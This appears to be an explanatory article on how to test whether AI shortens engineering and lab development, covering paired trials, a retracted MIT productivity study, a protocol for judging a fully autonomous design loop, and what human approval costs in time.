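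Smaller tasks make a trial affordable. A company could collect requirements for brackets, circuit boards or protein recipes and give each one to two teams, choosing at random which team uses AI. Both teams face the same problem, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out. If difficulty accounts for half the variance in the logarithms of the completion times, about 16 requirements would be enough to detect a 30 percent reduction in completion time. The trial would then need 32 small projects, compared with 62 without pairing. Finishing small tasks faster would not necessarily shorten a large project, just as finishing a chip's circuits faster would not necessarily shorten the whole chip project.

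### A trial that nobody could check

In November 2024, a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, appeared to report a much larger randomised trial, in which a US company gave AI tools to 1,018 materials researchers. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data*, the paper claimed that teams with AI produced 44 percent more new materials, 39 percent more patents and 17 percent more product innovations. Two leading MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it, and Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* notes that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service referred to it.

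MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 2025) states that the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in the paper. Acemoglu and Autor, who had raised concerns about the paper, also said that nobody should rely on its findings. The figures are therefore not evidence about AI in either direction. MIT has not published the outcome of its review, citing student privacy laws.

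The paper did not name the company, so readers could not ask it whether the trial took place. A materials scientist lists other warning signs in The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*. Very few US companies employ so many materials researchers, and it would be odd for one to run such a careful trial and then give the data anonymously to a single student. Almost every result was also clear and statistically significant, but real trials of something this complicated usually produce some ambiguous results.

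Randomisation makes a comparison fair only if the trial happened as described. A company that reports a shorter development cycle should at least confirm publicly that the projects exist. If the details are secret, an independent auditor could check the project dates against records held by other companies, such as a supplier's invoice for a prototype or a test laboratory's report.

### A test of a complete loop

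A trial could show that AI saves time even if engineers diagnosed every failure. Testing for a complete loop therefore requires other conditions:

| Condition | What it rules out |
| --- | --- |
| People fix the requirement, budget and clock in advance | Lowering the target after a failure, or choosing flattering dates |
| The task is new to the system and its developers | Copying a known design, or preparing the software for one product |
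| An independent laboratory does the final physical tests | Simulator errors, and mistakes in the loop's own test step like A-Lab's |
| The system has to diagnose at least one real failure | A first attempt that happened to work |
| A log records every human intervention | Engineers quietly rescuing the project |
| The developers report all attempts | One success picked from many failures |
| The system repeats the test on different tasks | A loop that works for only one product |

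An outside organisation could write ten requirements for small physical products, such as a bracket, an antenna and a valve. It might allow 90 days and five prototypes for each. Timing would start when the AI system receives the requirement and stop when an independent laboratory confirms that a prototype meets it. The developers would have to freeze their software beforehand so that they couldn't tailor it to the task. They would separately report the time spent building the system.

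A new task can involve an ordinary product, such as a bracket with an unusual combination of loads and space limits, if the organisation writes the requirement after the AI model's training has ended and checks that no published design already meets it. The system may run its own tests during development, but it should have no control over the final test. For that test, the laboratory should use several copies of the product and conditions that the requirement covers but the system has not tried.

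Making sure something fails is harder. The organisation could give the tasks to human engineers beforehand and keep only those where the first prototype usually fails. It could also plant a fault, such as a batch of weak steel or a vibration table that shakes harder than its dial shows. King lists being able to "distinguish a failed theory from a failed experiment" among the requirements for greater autonomy, and the faulty table would test that. The ten tasks should include both planted faults, which are easier to score because the organisation knows the right answer, and natural failures, which are more realistic.

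Equipment will also break down during the test. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026), Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues staged three common faults: a robot that stopped halfway through moving a glass vial, a missing vial holder and a dropped vial. People fixed them by steering the robot arm with a hand controller while watching through a camera. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) calls robust recovery from faults in automated laboratories "still immature", so a test that barred people from fixing equipment would mostly measure the robots' reliability.

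Picking up the dropped vial counts as declared manual work if the AI system asks a technician to do it, but as a human intervention if the technician acts before being asked. The log should also cover routine work that is easy to overlook. *Automating Care by Self-maintainability for Full Laboratory Automation* (2025) gives examples such as refilling supplies, preparing equipment and checking that an instrument is available.

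Software can keep much of this log. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an AI agent chose measurements in a chemistry laboratory, and the laboratory's software checked and recorded each request. Recording what people do is harder because a quick fix may not seem worth writing down. Messages, code changes and video of the equipment would help an auditor find missing entries. A loop that finishes with three human interventions totalling 40 minutes is incomplete but still impressive, and the log would show how close it came to running without help.

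The developers should register every attempt before it starts. If a system succeeds 10 percent of the time and its developers try 20 tasks, they have an 88 percent chance of at least one success to announce. If it succeeds in ten out of ten attempts, they can be 95 percent confident that it succeeds at least 74 percent of the time on tasks of that kind. King also wants other laboratories to reproduce such results, because repeating them on the same equipment could repeat the same errors.

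Showing that the loop is also fast would require human teams to work on the same ten requirements, with the same workshop and clock. With only ten pairs, and under the same assumptions about variation, the comparison would reliably detect a time saving only if it were about 40 percent or more.

### Whether speed requires full autonomy

A company that only wants its next pump sooner does not need a complete loop. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, researchers approved the limits of each series of experiments, and the agent chose what to measure within them. In tests on archived data with a capped number of measurements, the agent found the best reaction conditions earlier than random ordering would on average, provided the cap was not too tight. Engineers can also diagnose a failure faster than an AI system, in which case removing them would lengthen the project.

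Supervision may be worth some delay as well. Le Houx argues that full autonomy is too risky at large shared X-ray and neutron facilities, where visiting scientists get only 48 to 96 hours and a mistake could damage unique equipment. He prefers an agent that proposes changes and a person who can veto them.

How much human involvement slows the loop depends heavily on when the loop has to wait for a person. An automated laboratory that needs six hours for each round can complete 28 rounds a week by running day and night. If someone who works from nine to five on weekdays has to approve every round, the laboratory can start only two rounds each weekday, at nine and at three, or ten a week. Even if each approval takes only ten minutes, waiting for approvals reduces the number of rounds by almost two-thirds. Approving a week's experiments together would avoid nearly all of that delay and still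 leave a person in charge. For a pump whose rounds take six weeks each, waiting for an approval would rarely add more than a weekend to a round.

Full autonomy matters more for the number of projects a company can run. If every project needs an experienced engineer to diagnose its failures, a company with 20 such engineers cannot run a thousand projects at once, no matter how quickly its AI system produces designs.
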